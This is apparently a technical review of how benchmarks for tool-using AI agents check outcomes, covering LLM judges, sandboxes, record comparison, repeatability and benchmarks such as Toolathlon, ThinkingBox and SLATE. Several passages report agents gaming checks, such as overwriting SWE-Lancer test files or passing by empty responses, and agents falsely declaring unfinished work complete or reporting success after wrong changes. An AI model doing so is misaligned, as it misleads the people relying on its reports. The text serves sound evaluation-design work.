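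Three different judges gave highly correlated results across all 101 tasks in LiveMCP-101, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the tasks' objective answers. When the judge has a current reference, it mostly has to recognize that "$1,250" and "1250 US dollars" are the same amount. This is the best case for an LLM judge, and it requires someone to have produced a correct reference.

A narrow list of criteria works less well when the agent has to change something. For the lamp, the criterion "the correct item is cancelled" is precise, but a judge that reads only the agent's message cannot apply it. Mo and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to find evidence for each criterion in the raw tool outputs. That would help with the kettle, because an earlier result shows which item `I-2` is. It would fail if a tool reported success without making the change, because the error would then be visible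 only in the records.

Many real requests need both kinds of grading. If the lamp customer also asked for advice on a replacement, a program could check the cancellation and the refund, and a judge could grade the advice. Before relying on the judge, a developer should have people grade a sample of runs from each agent and measure how often the judge accepts failures. If the true rate is 20%, a sample of 60 failed runs gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. MCP-AgentBench checked its judge on only 60 answers in total, including successes, so the check is weak evidence of how often the judge accepts failures.

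## What makes an outcome checkable and repeatable?

A program can grade a task without a judge if the benchmark fixes the records at the start, controls everything that can change them, and specifies how they should look at the end. Without that control, a wrong final record might be the agent's fault or might have been wrong from the start. How much control a benchmark has depends mostly on where its tool results come from.

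### Four sources of tool results

Suppose the agent has cancelled the lamp and calls `get_order` again to check. If the shop is a live service, it returns the current order, with the lamp cancelled. If the benchmark replays stored responses, the agent may get a recording of the first `get_order`, in which the lamp is still open. A language model simulating the shop would probably report the cancellation if it can see the earlier calls, but it might also report a different price for the rug. In a coded sandbox, each tool is an ordinary program that reads and writes the benchmark's own database, so the reply is correct every time.

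| Source of results | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | A route nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live service | highest, including outages | little to build, but fees and repairs continue | low | works if the service allows it |
| stored responses | real but dated | one round of recording | exact for recorded calls | fails at the first unrecorded call |
| language model | plausible, sometimes false | little to build, then a model call for every tool call | varies unless someone saves the replies | gets a reply, perhaps an invented one |
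| coded sandbox | as good as the code | high to build, low to run | exact | works if the code covers it |

Changes to live services can break tasks in a benchmark. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that website redesigns had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a desktop computer. The faults lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Live services also limit which tasks a benchmark can include, because test agents should not take actions such as issuing real refunds.

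For very large catalogues, language models may be the only affordable substitute for live services. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,011 tool descriptions and rejected live services because of their cost, instability and privacy risks. It trained models on about 242,000 real requests and responses to imitate the tools, and combined these models with stored responses and fixed rules. However, its simulator is meant for training agents rather than testing them. A few false replies among thousands of practice runs may do little harm, but in a test a single false reply can decide whether a task passes.

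A coded sandbox gives the agent the most freedom while keeping the standard of correctness fixed. If the agent looks up the lamp order by postcode instead of email, the code searches the same database and finds the same customer. But the sandbox contains only the complications its programmers thought of. A real shop might reject a refund to an expired card, but the sandbox won't unless somebody wrote that rule. Building a sandbox also takes a lot of work, although automatic generation, the subject of *ClawEnvKit* (2026), may reduce it.

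### Comparing the records

ComplexMCP, the benchmark with seven simulated applications, has precise formulas for grading by records. Li and colleagues treat the whole environment as a set of labelled values, such as the status of each item in each order. They compare three versions of it: the records at the start, the correct final records and the records the agent left. $T$ is the number of values that have to change, and $M$ is how many of those the agent set correctly. $M_b$ counts the values that should have stayed the same but didn't. The completion rate and the rate of unwanted change are

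$$R_c = \frac{M}{T}, \qquad R_b = \frac{M_b}{T}$$

and a run succeeds only if $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0$.

In the lamp task, three values have to change. Suppose the agent gets all three right but cancels the kettle as well:

| Value | At the start | Correct result | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp status | open | cancelled | cancelled |
| refund amount | none | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| refund card | none | `card-77` | `card-77` |
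| kettle status | open | open | cancelled |
| rug status | open | open | open |

The customer got everything she asked for but also lost her kettle. Here $R_c$ is 3/3, or 1, and $R_b$ is 1/3, so the run fails.

$R_b$ doesn't measure all the harm an agent does. If the agent had left the kettle alone but refunded 125.00, the refund amount would count as a required change made incorrectly. $R_c$ would fall to 2/3 and $R_b$ would stay at 0, even though the shop would have lost 85.00.

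The comparison has to leave out some values. A refund gets a new reference number and time on every run, so a program that compared them would fail every agent. Li and colleagues leave out timestamps and random identifiers that don't affect correctness. The designer has to decide field by field, because some times do matter, such as a delivery time the customer asked for.

The formulas also assume a single correct result, and Li and colleagues wrote their tasks to have only one. If the customer would accept the money on either of two cards, the program needs two sets of correct records. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark designers includes the general rule that the correct records should cover every successful result. They also recommend that the comparison include values that ought to stay the same and be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely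 to pass.

### Repeatable tools and variable runs

ComplexMCP's seed makes its tools repeatable, but two runs can still differ because the model may make different calls.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each task with the temperature at zero, a setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely next token. Even so, on 161 tasks without a simulated user, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% at least once but 70.8% all three times. Most of the tools were simulated services that started each run in the same state, so most of the difference probably comes from the model itself.

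A simulated user adds more variation. In another 38 tasks, the agent advises a client, played by a language model, who reveals the important facts only when asked. The same model also grades the advice. Ye and colleagues reran these tasks with other models in both roles, and the share of tasks that each agent passed three times out of three changed a lot:

| Client and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
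|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

When GPT-5.4 became both the client and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost half its successes and fell from second place to third. Because both roles changed at once, we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 gave less information as the client or judged more strictly. With 38 tasks, each task is worth 2.6 percentage points, so some of the smaller gaps in score amount to a single task.

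A designer could remove the variation that a simulated user introduces by scripting the user's lines, as BFCL does, but a scripted user can't answer a question the designer didn't expect. Benchmarks usually keep the simulated user instead and run each task many times.

### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

Microsoft's ThinkingBox does this on a large scale. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe 507 tasks from five invented businesses: a shop, a travel company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of an online bank and a consultancy. They ran every model 20 times on every task.

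Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one of the travel tasks, in which a customer asks for a quiet room. The agent has to ask for her booking reference and what she means by "quiet", which is away from elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must contain her request and the ticket must be closed with the right resolution. An agent fails if it only tells the customer that it has added her request.

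Before each attempt, ThinkingBox starts new copies of the tool servers and loads the original records. Afterwards it collects the final records and shuts the servers down. Without this reset, an agent could find that an earlier attempt had already requested the quiet room.

A program grades the quiet-room task by computing a hash of the final database, which is a short code derived from the database's whole contents, and comparing it with the hash of the correct database. Any wrong, missing or extra change should produce a different code. Unlike $R_c$, the hash can't show how close the agent came, but the check is quick and doesn't require a particular sequence of actions.

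The agent also has to warn the customer that the room is subject to availability. No database field records this warning, so a language model checks the final message for it. 30 of the 507 tasks include such a check. A run passes only if it meets every check.

The results show how much an average can hide:

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
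| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average score, and the difference is well within the margin of error. But Claude Opus 5 passed about 241 tasks on every attempt, while GPT-5.4 passed only 128. GPT-5.4 failed 45 tasks on every attempt and had mixed results on the other 334. A business that wanted to leave some kinds of request entirely to an agent could probably leave far more of them to Claude Opus 5.

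Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes the weaker models look much better than they are. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.3% of the tasks at least once. That would be useful if somebody could check each attempt and undo the failures, but another attempt doesn't help a customer whose booking the agent has just changed wrongly.

Li, Ko and colleagues also sorted the failed runs of 14 models. On average, about 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. In another 10%, the agent successfully changed a record but made the wrong change, and sometimes reported success anyway.

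Because the verdicts are automatic, developers can also use them as training rewards. Li, Ko and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's average from 51.7% to 60.8% this way. Faults in a check matter more during training, because an agent rewarded for passing may learn to exploit them.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some tasks have no permissible solution. For example, a passenger may ask for a ticket change that the airline's policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then identical to the starting one.

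Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent could pass these tasks in τ-bench without doing anything. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%.

They found a smaller fault in the check on what the agent tells the customer. The program checks only that the agent's messages contain the right text, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks.

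This doesn't mean that 38 points of every airline score are undeserved. A good agent passes the same tasks by reading the policy and explaining the refusal. But the check can't distinguish that agent from one that crashed before making a change, so a score of 40% should be compared with 38% rather than zero. A designer could require the final message to explain the refusal, or require evidence that the agent looked up the booking. (ComplexMCP's formulas couldn't score such a task at all, because $T$ would be zero.)

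Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it, and seven had checks that didn't reliably indicate success. In SWE-Lancer, which sets paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Claw-Eval prevents this by adding its grading scripts only after the agent has stopped.

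### Corrected answer keys

A final-state check is only as good as its record of the correct state. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 of the 50 have known faults. Some have wrong answer keys, some contradict the policy and some are ambiguous. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version lists a further fault, which is that some tasks have dates in the past that make the requested action impossible.

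Agents can pass some faulty tasks. The best average on the original 50 tasks is 58.8%, but an agent that passed all 26 sound tasks and none of the others would score 52%. The best-scoring agent must therefore have passed at least three faulty tasks on average, and perhaps some of them rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Princeton now uses only the 26 tasks without known errors for its main results, which makes the score less precise. At a success rate of 73%, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 26 tasks, compared with six for the full 50.

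Repairing the tasks avoids this loss. Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, has adopted corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from researchers at Amazon and several from Anthropic. According to Sierra's *tau2-bench* code page, τ³-bench, released in March 2026, includes more than 75 task fixes. The airline score of 73.0% from January 2026 predates that release, so it can't safely be compared with scores on the corrected tasks.

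*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the Amazon work behind many of the fixes, estimates that each additional wrong step that changes the records cuts the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. With a 92% cut in the odds, an agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time would succeed 24% of the time. Part of this effect comes from how τ-bench grades, because it compares databases and a lookup can't change them.

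Answer keys can also contradict the instructions. Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of command-line tasks, changed 28 of them in version 2.1. One had told the agent to write a query for the PostgreSQL database, but its tests required output from Spark SQL, a different system. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable after the corrections, and none remains unsolved. A success rate of zero may therefore be a reason to inspect the task before drawing conclusions about the agents.

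### A correct result reached by a forbidden step

Even a perfect answer key describes only the end of a run. An agent might open another customer's order, which shows her address and card, before it finds the right one. Reading an order changes no records, so $R_c$ is 1, $R_b$ is 0 and the run passes.

Claw-Eval addresses this by keeping a record of what the agent did as well as what it left behind. Each simulated service writes every request it receives, with its arguments, to an audit log outside the agent's control. Of the 300 tasks, 86 have rules against particular actions, 125 in all, such as emailing someone the task didn't authorize or closing a ticket before solving the problem. After the run, a program searches the tool calls and logs for violations. The score is

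$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}})$$

where $s_{\text{completion}}$ measures how much of the task the agent completed and $s_{\text{robustness}}$ how well it recovered from temporary tool failures. A single violation sets $s_{\text{safety}}$ to 0, and with it the whole score. *ClawEnvKit* uses the same rule. Ye and colleagues argue that an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action isn't partly fit for use. They treat minor and serious violations alike but record the type of each one, so a researcher who disagrees could apply smaller penalties.

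In one task, the agent gets an email request to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. Writing to any of them without asking which one is meant is a violation. If the agent guessed correctly, the final records could look the same as if it had asked, so a check of those records alone might miss the violation. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts.

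Ye and colleagues tested whether a language model could find violations without the program by giving Gemini 3 Flash the full transcripts of more than 2,000 runs and the grading program's code. Gemini missed 12 of the 27 violations the program had found, or 44%. Human reviewers who didn't know which system had flagged each case confirmed all 12. With nine more models included, Gemini missed 37 of 96 violations, or 39%.

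These figures are evidence against relying on a judge, but they don't measure how many violations a final-state check would miss. The 12 cases the judge missed included irreversible actions taken before confirmation, which might leave correct records. They also included unauthorized transactions and changes that corrupted later data, which a good comparison of the records should catch. Ye and colleagues don't report how many cases were of each kind.

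Even with the audit logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms, so the advantage came from running the rules as code. An audit log is most useful with a program that searches it for specific calls. In the lamp shop, a rule could forbid any call to `get_order` for an order that belongs to someone else, and the program would find the violation even though the call changed no records.

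This works only for actions that somebody thought to forbid. The other 214 tasks in Claw-Eval have no such rules, and a requirement such as "explain the fee clearly before charging it" is hard to turn into one. A log can also show that an agent sent a request without showing that the request had any effect. CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack vulnerable websites, originally counted one kind of attack as successful if the word `SLEEP` appeared in the database log, even if the database never ran the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated success by 32.5 percentage points. A dependable check for that attack needs evidence that the command ran. Checking the lamp task dependably likewise requires looking at the final order as well as the calls.

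## What do benchmarks built on real applications add?

The lamp shop could run on WooCommerce, an open-source program that real online shops use, instead of a coded sandbox. The rules for refunds, stock and order status would then come from working software, so the benchmark's author wouldn't have to invent them.

MCP makes this much easier, because benchmark authors can often download servers that other people have written. For the 32 applications in Toolathlon, Li and colleagues used 15 existing servers as they were, but still had to revise another 13 and write four themselves. Many of the published servers had bugs or lacked a tool that a task needed.

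### Hosting tasks that change data

Tasks that only read data are easy to host because they leave the service unchanged. Any number of agents can look up the same share price. But if an agent cancels an order for a lamp, somebody has to restore the order before the next run. Two agents using the same shop at once could also spoil each other's results.

The starting data is also hard to set up on third-party services. Li and colleagues give the example of a Gmail inbox with hundreds of emails from different senders. Everyone who used the benchmark would have to register hundreds of Google accounts to create this inbox, then reset it before each run.

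Toolathlon replaces some of the best-known services with open-source programs that run on the tester's own computer. It uses Poste.io instead of Gmail for email, and WooCommerce instead of Shopify. Each program runs in a container, an isolated copy that a script can start, fill with accounts and records, and delete. Of Toolathlon's 18 servers that can change data, ten work entirely on local resources. Seven others, including those for GitHub, Notion and Google Sheets, still act on remote services.

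Local hosting lets benchmark developers run real software from a starting state they control. It is somewhat less realistic than using live services, because managing a Poste.io inbox doesn't expose an agent to Gmail's own limits and error messages.

### Toolathlon's tasks

The 108 tasks cover areas such as teaching, finance, online retail and software operations, and most require several applications. To grade a programming assignment, for example, the agent must find the students' emails, download the attached Python files, run each one, and enter a mark of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course management program. Only each student's latest submission counts.

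For 72 of the tasks, Li and colleagues prepared a starting state, such as a course with dozens of students or a shop with hundreds of products. The other tasks need no setup.

Li and colleagues also kept the requests vague, as real ones often are. In one task, the user asks the agent to audit the security of a computer cluster and put the results in the "Week3" sheet, without describing the format. The agent has to open the sheets for the first two weeks and copy their layout. They put the missing details in the records, where a careful agent can find them, so the task still has one correct result and can be graded.

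Each task has its own checking script. Some scripts compare the agent's work with a fixed answer, while others look up the correct answer at the time of the run, for example when a task asks about train times or NVIDIA's current shareholders.

Toolathlon's catalogue has 604 tools, but an agent sees only 28 to 128 in any one task, with an average of 69.9. Each task loads fewer than ten servers, all useful for the task, and a few general tools such as web search. Many of the tools are still distractors, because loading a server loads all its tools, but they mostly belong to applications that the agent needs anyway. Toolathlon therefore doesn't test whether an agent can find the right application among 32.

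### From 38.6% to about 80%

In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average success rate of the models tested, 38.6% over three attempts at each task. GPT-5 scored 30.6%, and 29.0% when set to reason for longer. The best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 20.1%.

By March 2026, GPT-5.4 led Li and colleagues' own leaderboard with 54.6%. In June, according to the website Agentpedia, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 both reached 61.7%. That month Li and colleagues also released a final version, Toolathlon-Verified, after people had reviewed the requests, correct answers and checking scripts. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable:

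| Date | Version | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | original | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% |
| March 2026 | original | GPT-5.4 | 54.6% |
| June 2026 | original | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 61.7% |
| July 2026 | verified | Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% |
| September 2026 | verified | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% |

The jump between June and July mostly reflects the new version. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% on the original. On the verified version, it scored 76.2% on the public leaderboard and 79.9% in tests by Anthropic, which published the July results in its technical report on Claude Opus 5. The settings may have differed, but corrected tasks probably account for most of the 16 to 20 point difference. If so, some of the failures in October 2025 were caused by faulty tasks, though we can't tell how many without running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the new version.

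Models improved quickly on the original tasks, gaining 23 points in eight months, but results on the verified version show little sign of further progress. Fable 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, and safety filters explain only part of the gap. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its filters on and the older models with theirs off. The filters ended four of the 324 runs, and these counted as failures. In another 11 runs, an older model completed some or all of the work. If all four stopped runs had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%.

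Reliability has improved even more than the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 56 of the original tasks at least once in three attempts but only 22 of them every time. Claude Opus 5 solved 94 of the verified tasks at least once and 79 every time. Among tasks solved at least once, the share solved every time rose from 39% to 84%, although some of the earlier inconsistency may have come from faulty tasks.

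### How long the tasks are

Li and colleagues compared task lengths by counting the turns in which Claude Sonnet 4 called tools. Using one model for the whole comparison removes the differences between models' habits:

| Benchmark | Tasks | MCP servers | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 70 | 5.6 |
| MCP-Universe | 231 | 11 | 7.5 |
| MCPMark | 127 | 5 | 18.5 |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 32 | 26.8 |

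Benchmarks with more applications do not necessarily have longer tasks. LiveMCPBench has 14 times as many servers as MCPMark, but its tasks take less than a third as many turns. A benchmark can also have long tasks without using real applications. Gaia2, which simulates everyday work on a phone, averages 22.5 turns.

These counts measure what one agent did, which can be more than a task requires if the agent searches the wrong folders, or less if it gives up early. On Toolathlon, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 8.3 turns and succeeded on 3.7% of tasks.

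### Three other benchmarks

The 127 tasks in *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) take many turns because most of them change data. They are set in five environments: Notion, GitHub, a folder of files, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. In one task, the agent must update an online résumé in Notion by deleting an old project, adding a new one and creating a section with at least three skills. A program then checks the page. An agent that replaced the project but listed only one new skill would fail.

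The experts who wrote the tasks tested the checking programs by altering the final records by hand and making sure that each program accepted correct results and rejected wrong ones. They also gave an extra review to tasks that no model could solve. These precautions guard against wrong answer keys and impossible tasks, which auditors have found in other benchmarks.

MCPMark's five servers have between 9 tools (PostgreSQL) and 94 (GitHub). If each task loads only the server it is about, an agent sees about 30 tools on average, less than half as many as in Toolathlon. MCPMark's requests, which average 289 words, are also more explicit. Li and colleagues object that the requests often spell out the steps, which leaves the agent less to plan.

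GPT-5 succeeded on 52.6% of MCPMark's tasks, compared with 30.6% of Toolathlon's. It passed 43 of MCPMark's 127 tasks (33.9%) on all four attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 both averaged below 30% on MCPMark. Newer models have replaced all three, so these scores, like Toolathlon's from October 2025, are a baseline. Wu and colleagues also found that models generally did better with local files than with remote services such as Notion, possibly because file operations are more common in training data.

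MCP-Universe, which Luo and colleagues released in 2025, is closer to a read-only benchmark. Its 231 tasks use 11 servers, and a program checks the results. About 90% of the tasks involve a single application, and Wu and colleagues describe the tasks as mostly reading. This design makes the benchmark easier to host and gives it more tasks than Toolathlon or MCPMark, but its results are weak evidence of whether an agent can carry a change through several applications.

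EnterpriseOps-Gym uses programs to check agents' work on simulated office tasks, including the human-resources tasks that Ke and colleagues used to study growing catalogues. By the last stage of their study, the human-resources agent had about as many tools as an agent in an average Toolathlon task. The highest score they reported for growing tool sets was 38.6%, by MemToolAgent, which can carry information from earlier tasks to later ones. This score can't be compared directly with the others, because Ke and colleagues added the tools in stages and let the agent adapt as it went, but it does suggest that simulated office work isn't necessarily easier than work in real applications.

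### Where the agents failed

Real applications often return far more text than an agent can use, such as the full code of a web page or every row of a database. Depending on the model, about 15% to 35% of Toolathlon runs included at least one oversized result. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though many of the tasks were logically simple, such as comparing prices.

The harness affects how much an agent loses in these cases. Toolathlon's harness cuts off any result at 100,000 characters and lets the agent page through the rest. If the conversation still grows too long, the harness removes everything except the user's request and a preview of the last ten turns. The agent can search the removed text, but it first has to notice that something is missing.

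Tool errors were common too. Agents sometimes called tools that didn't exist, though the leading models rarely did. More often, a real tool returned an error because an argument was wrong or a record didn't exist. Models that caused more of these errors didn't have clearly lower success rates, perhaps because agents can learn how a tool works from its error messages. But when Li and colleagues compared each model's runs with and without errors, most models did worse in the runs with errors, and GPT-5 did much worse. Harder tasks probably produce both more errors and more failures, so this comparison doesn't show how many runs failed because of an error.

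Many agents did only part of the task. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to read the work of more than ten developers and copy their tasks to a Notion page. It looked through only some of the files, and the page had 91 rows instead of 116. Another task required a spreadsheet of hit songs with one sheet for each year of the 1940s. After 66 turns, Grok Code Fast 1 had finished only the sheet for 1940. It said the user could repeat the same steps for the other years and declared the work complete.

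Some omissions were harder to foresee. Claude Sonnet 4 made 47 tool calls to find the best of ten versions of a trained model and publish it with a description. It chose the right version but failed because it didn't upload the images used in the description. Nobody had mentioned the images, but it would have seen that they were needed if it had read the page it published.

These failures may explain why success did not keep falling as tasks took more turns. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns that models took. The group with the fewest turns was the easiest, but the other two were about equally hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did slightly better on the longest tasks than on the middle group. If each extra step only added another chance of a mistake, the longest tasks should have been the hardest. However, a task that agents abandon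 early has a low turn count, so some tasks in the middle group may need more work than their count suggests.

Newer models must make fewer of these mistakes on Toolathlon, since Claude Opus 5 fails only about one run in five. It is less clear which mistakes remain, because Anthropic reports success rates without classifying the failures. Other benchmarks from 2026 suggest that the same problems persist in harder settings. In most failures on Microsoft's ThinkingBox, the agent didn't recover from an error or obstacle, and agents in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench still stopped before properly checking their work.

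### The price of realism

A graduate student takes four to six hours to build a Toolathlon task, and each round of checking takes about five more. Even with only one round of checking, that is roughly ten hours per task and over 1,000 hours for the whole benchmark. MCPMark's tasks took three to five hours each, with language models helping to write them.

This expense keeps the benchmarks small, and small benchmarks give imprecise scores. If an agent succeeds on half of 108 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

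$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{108}} = 0.094$$

or about nine percentage points either way. The agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 59%. For MCP-Universe's 231 tasks, the margin would be 6.4 points. Reducing it to three points would take 1,067 tasks, which at ten hours each is more than five years of full-time work for one person.

How much running every task three times reduces the margin of error depends on how much an agent's results vary between runs. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each task, three runs would cut the margin from 9.4 to 5.4 points. If it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest, the margin would stay at 9.4. Real agents are somewhere in between. The "± 2.7" that accompanies Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in Li and colleagues' results is much smaller because it measures only how the score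 varied between three runs of the same tasks, and leaves out how the score might differ on another set of 108 tasks.

The rise from 38.6% to 61.7% on the original tasks is too large to be due to chance. However, the order of the best models on the verified version could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.7 points, or two successful runs out of 324.

Live services add errors that no formula accounts for. To keep its runs comparable, Anthropic saved a copy of the financial data at the time of testing and kept the local programs at fixed versions. It left a few known faults in place, including a correct answer that refers to a code repository by a name its owner has since changed. Li and colleagues have kept a public log of problems and updates since December 2025. Outside changes also gradually broke tasks in Terminal-Bench, and repairing that damage was among the causes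 of the largest gains in pass rates on its corrected tasks.

Faults in the harness can lower scores too. On the public leaderboard for Toolathlon-Verified, 11 of Claude Opus 4.8's 324 runs produced no record of any work and counted as failures. Excluding them would have raised its score from 76.2% to about 79%, a bigger difference than the gap between any two of the three best models Anthropic tested.

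People still need to review results that programs have checked. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts examine 496 tasks from four other tool-use benchmarks, two graded mainly by programs and two by language models. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%). The faults in the program-graded benchmarks included wrong answer keys and comparisons that rejected harmless differences. Agents can produce more such differences in real applications. For instance, a checking script for the résumé task has to accept any sensible list of skills in any order.

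## Does any benchmark combine many tools, long tasks and checked outcomes?

Toolathlon has long tasks and a checking script for each one, but only 604 tools. ToolBench has 16,464 APIs, but its tasks are short and a language model grades them. In April 2026, Wei and colleagues released SLATE, a simulated online marketplace, and argued that no earlier benchmark had all four of these properties:

- a catalogue of at least 1,000 tools
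- tasks of at least ten steps
- tools that always return the same result for the same correct call
- enough information about each task for a program to check the final result

They seem to be right about the earlier benchmarks. It's less clear that SLATE has all four properties itself.

### A marketplace made of stored answers

Claude 3.7 wrote nearly everything in SLATE. It began with requests from buyers and sellers in 12 areas, such as shipping, pricing and returns. It then broke each request into a plan with high-level steps and substeps. If a substep needed a tool, Claude reused one it had invented or defined a new one. It later merged tools that did the same job.

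In one published example, a seller wants to give 15% off a water bottle to anyone who buys at least two. The plan has five calls:

| Substep | Tool | What it needs from earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| look up the bottle | `get_product_details` | nothing |
| set up the promotion | `create_promotion` | product ID |
| create the code for the checkout | `create_promo_code` | promotion ID |
| validate the promotion | `validate_promotion` | promotion ID |
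| activate the promotion | `activate_promotion` | promotion ID and code ID |

These tools are simulated and contain no working code. Claude wrote a plausible result for every call in the plan, and the simulator keeps the results in a lookup table. It returns the stored result if the agent calls the right tool with the right arguments, allowing for harmless differences such as another date format. Any other call gets an unhelpful default response. An agent that sets the discount to 50% by mistake therefore never receives the real promotion ID, and its later calls fail to match as well.

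A program compares the agent's final result with the reference result. Mistakes along the way don't count if the result is correct, so an agent could probably skip `validate_promotion` and still pass.

This makes tests with a large catalogue repeatable with little effort, and without live services or a judge. But SLATE takes its responses from a table and doesn't track changes to the shop's records. If the agent also deleted one of the seller's other promotions, it would get a default response and could still pass. In a coded sandbox, that promotion would be missing from the final records and the run would fail. ComplexMCP, the benchmark with seven simulated applications, has a separate measure for unwanted changes like this one.

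### What the agent doesn't have to do

SLATE gives the agent the whole plan along with the request, so the agent doesn't have to plan. At each substep, it decides whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. In the lamp shop, the plan would be to find the customer, list her orders, open the right one, cancel the lamp and refund the card. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

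The wording of the plan can matter too. In a separate test on 100 queries adapted from UltraTool, they made about a tenth of the tool-using substeps vaguer, for example by replacing an instruction to write a file with one to perform a file operation. Their best sampling-based method fell from 79.7% to 72.0%, and plain ReAct fell from 69.0% to 65.0%, although ReAct's drop is within the variation between runs.

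In SLATE, the agent still has to work out which tool fits each substep, because Claude had instructions to word the substeps differently from the tools' names. However, the published algorithm first uses a search program to select candidates for each substep, at most 100 in one version, so the agent doesn't choose among all 1,000 tools at once. ReAct used about 195,000 input tokens over 32 model calls per task, or about 6,100 per call, which is far too few to hold 1,000 tool descriptions. Only 253 of the tools appear in any plan, and the other 747 are distractors.

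The tasks may also be shorter than the ten-step threshold suggests. The instructions to Claude specified four to seven tool calls for 80% of tasks, two to four for another 10%, and seven or more for the remaining 10%. If Claude mostly followed them, most plans could reach ten steps only by including substeps that summarize information or make a decision without calling a tool. A typical SLATE task would then probably take about as many tool calls as the lamp task.

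### More attempts, more successes

Wei and colleagues tested several ways of running an agent on SLATE. In the table, tool match is the share of tool-using steps at which the agent chose the tool in the plan:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4: tool match | Claude Sonnet 4: tasks completed | Qwen2.5-7B: tool match | Qwen2.5-7B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 66.4% | 29.3% | 30.0% | 29.3% |
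| Reflexion | 61.5% | 44.7% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| LATS | 63.4% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| EGB with sampling | 68.5% | 54.0% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| EGB with model probabilities | not available | not available | 36.4% | 67.8% |

A ReAct agent gets one attempt. A Reflexion agent receives feedback on whether its attempt succeeded, writes notes on what might have gone wrong, and tries again. LATS searches a tree of possible continuations.

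Reflexion matched fewer tools than ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4, yet it completed 15 percentage points more tasks. It would be easy to conclude that choosing the recorded tool hardly matters, but the extra attempts are enough to explain the gain. If ReAct had two independent attempts, each with a 29.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.293)^2 = 0.50$$

which is already higher than Reflexion's 44.7%. In the Qwen tests, Reflexion made almost four times as many model calls per task as ReAct. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks again, so the calculation doesn't show that Reflexion's notes are useless. A fair test would give ReAct the same number of attempts and count any success.

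A shop agent wouldn't have this advantage, because its first attempt would already have changed the records.

Entropy-Guided Branching (EGB), which Wei and colleagues designed, chooses where to try again. At each step, the sampling version asks the model for ten answers and measures how much they disagree. If $p_t$ is the share of answers that choose tool $t$, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

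Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two tools. After a failed attempt, the program goes back to the step with the highest entropy and tries another tool that the model had suggested there. This is sensible, since Qwen's first choice differed from the plan in more than 93% of the highest-entropy steps. But it also differed in 51% of the lowest-entropy steps, so low entropy doesn't reliably indicate a correct choice.

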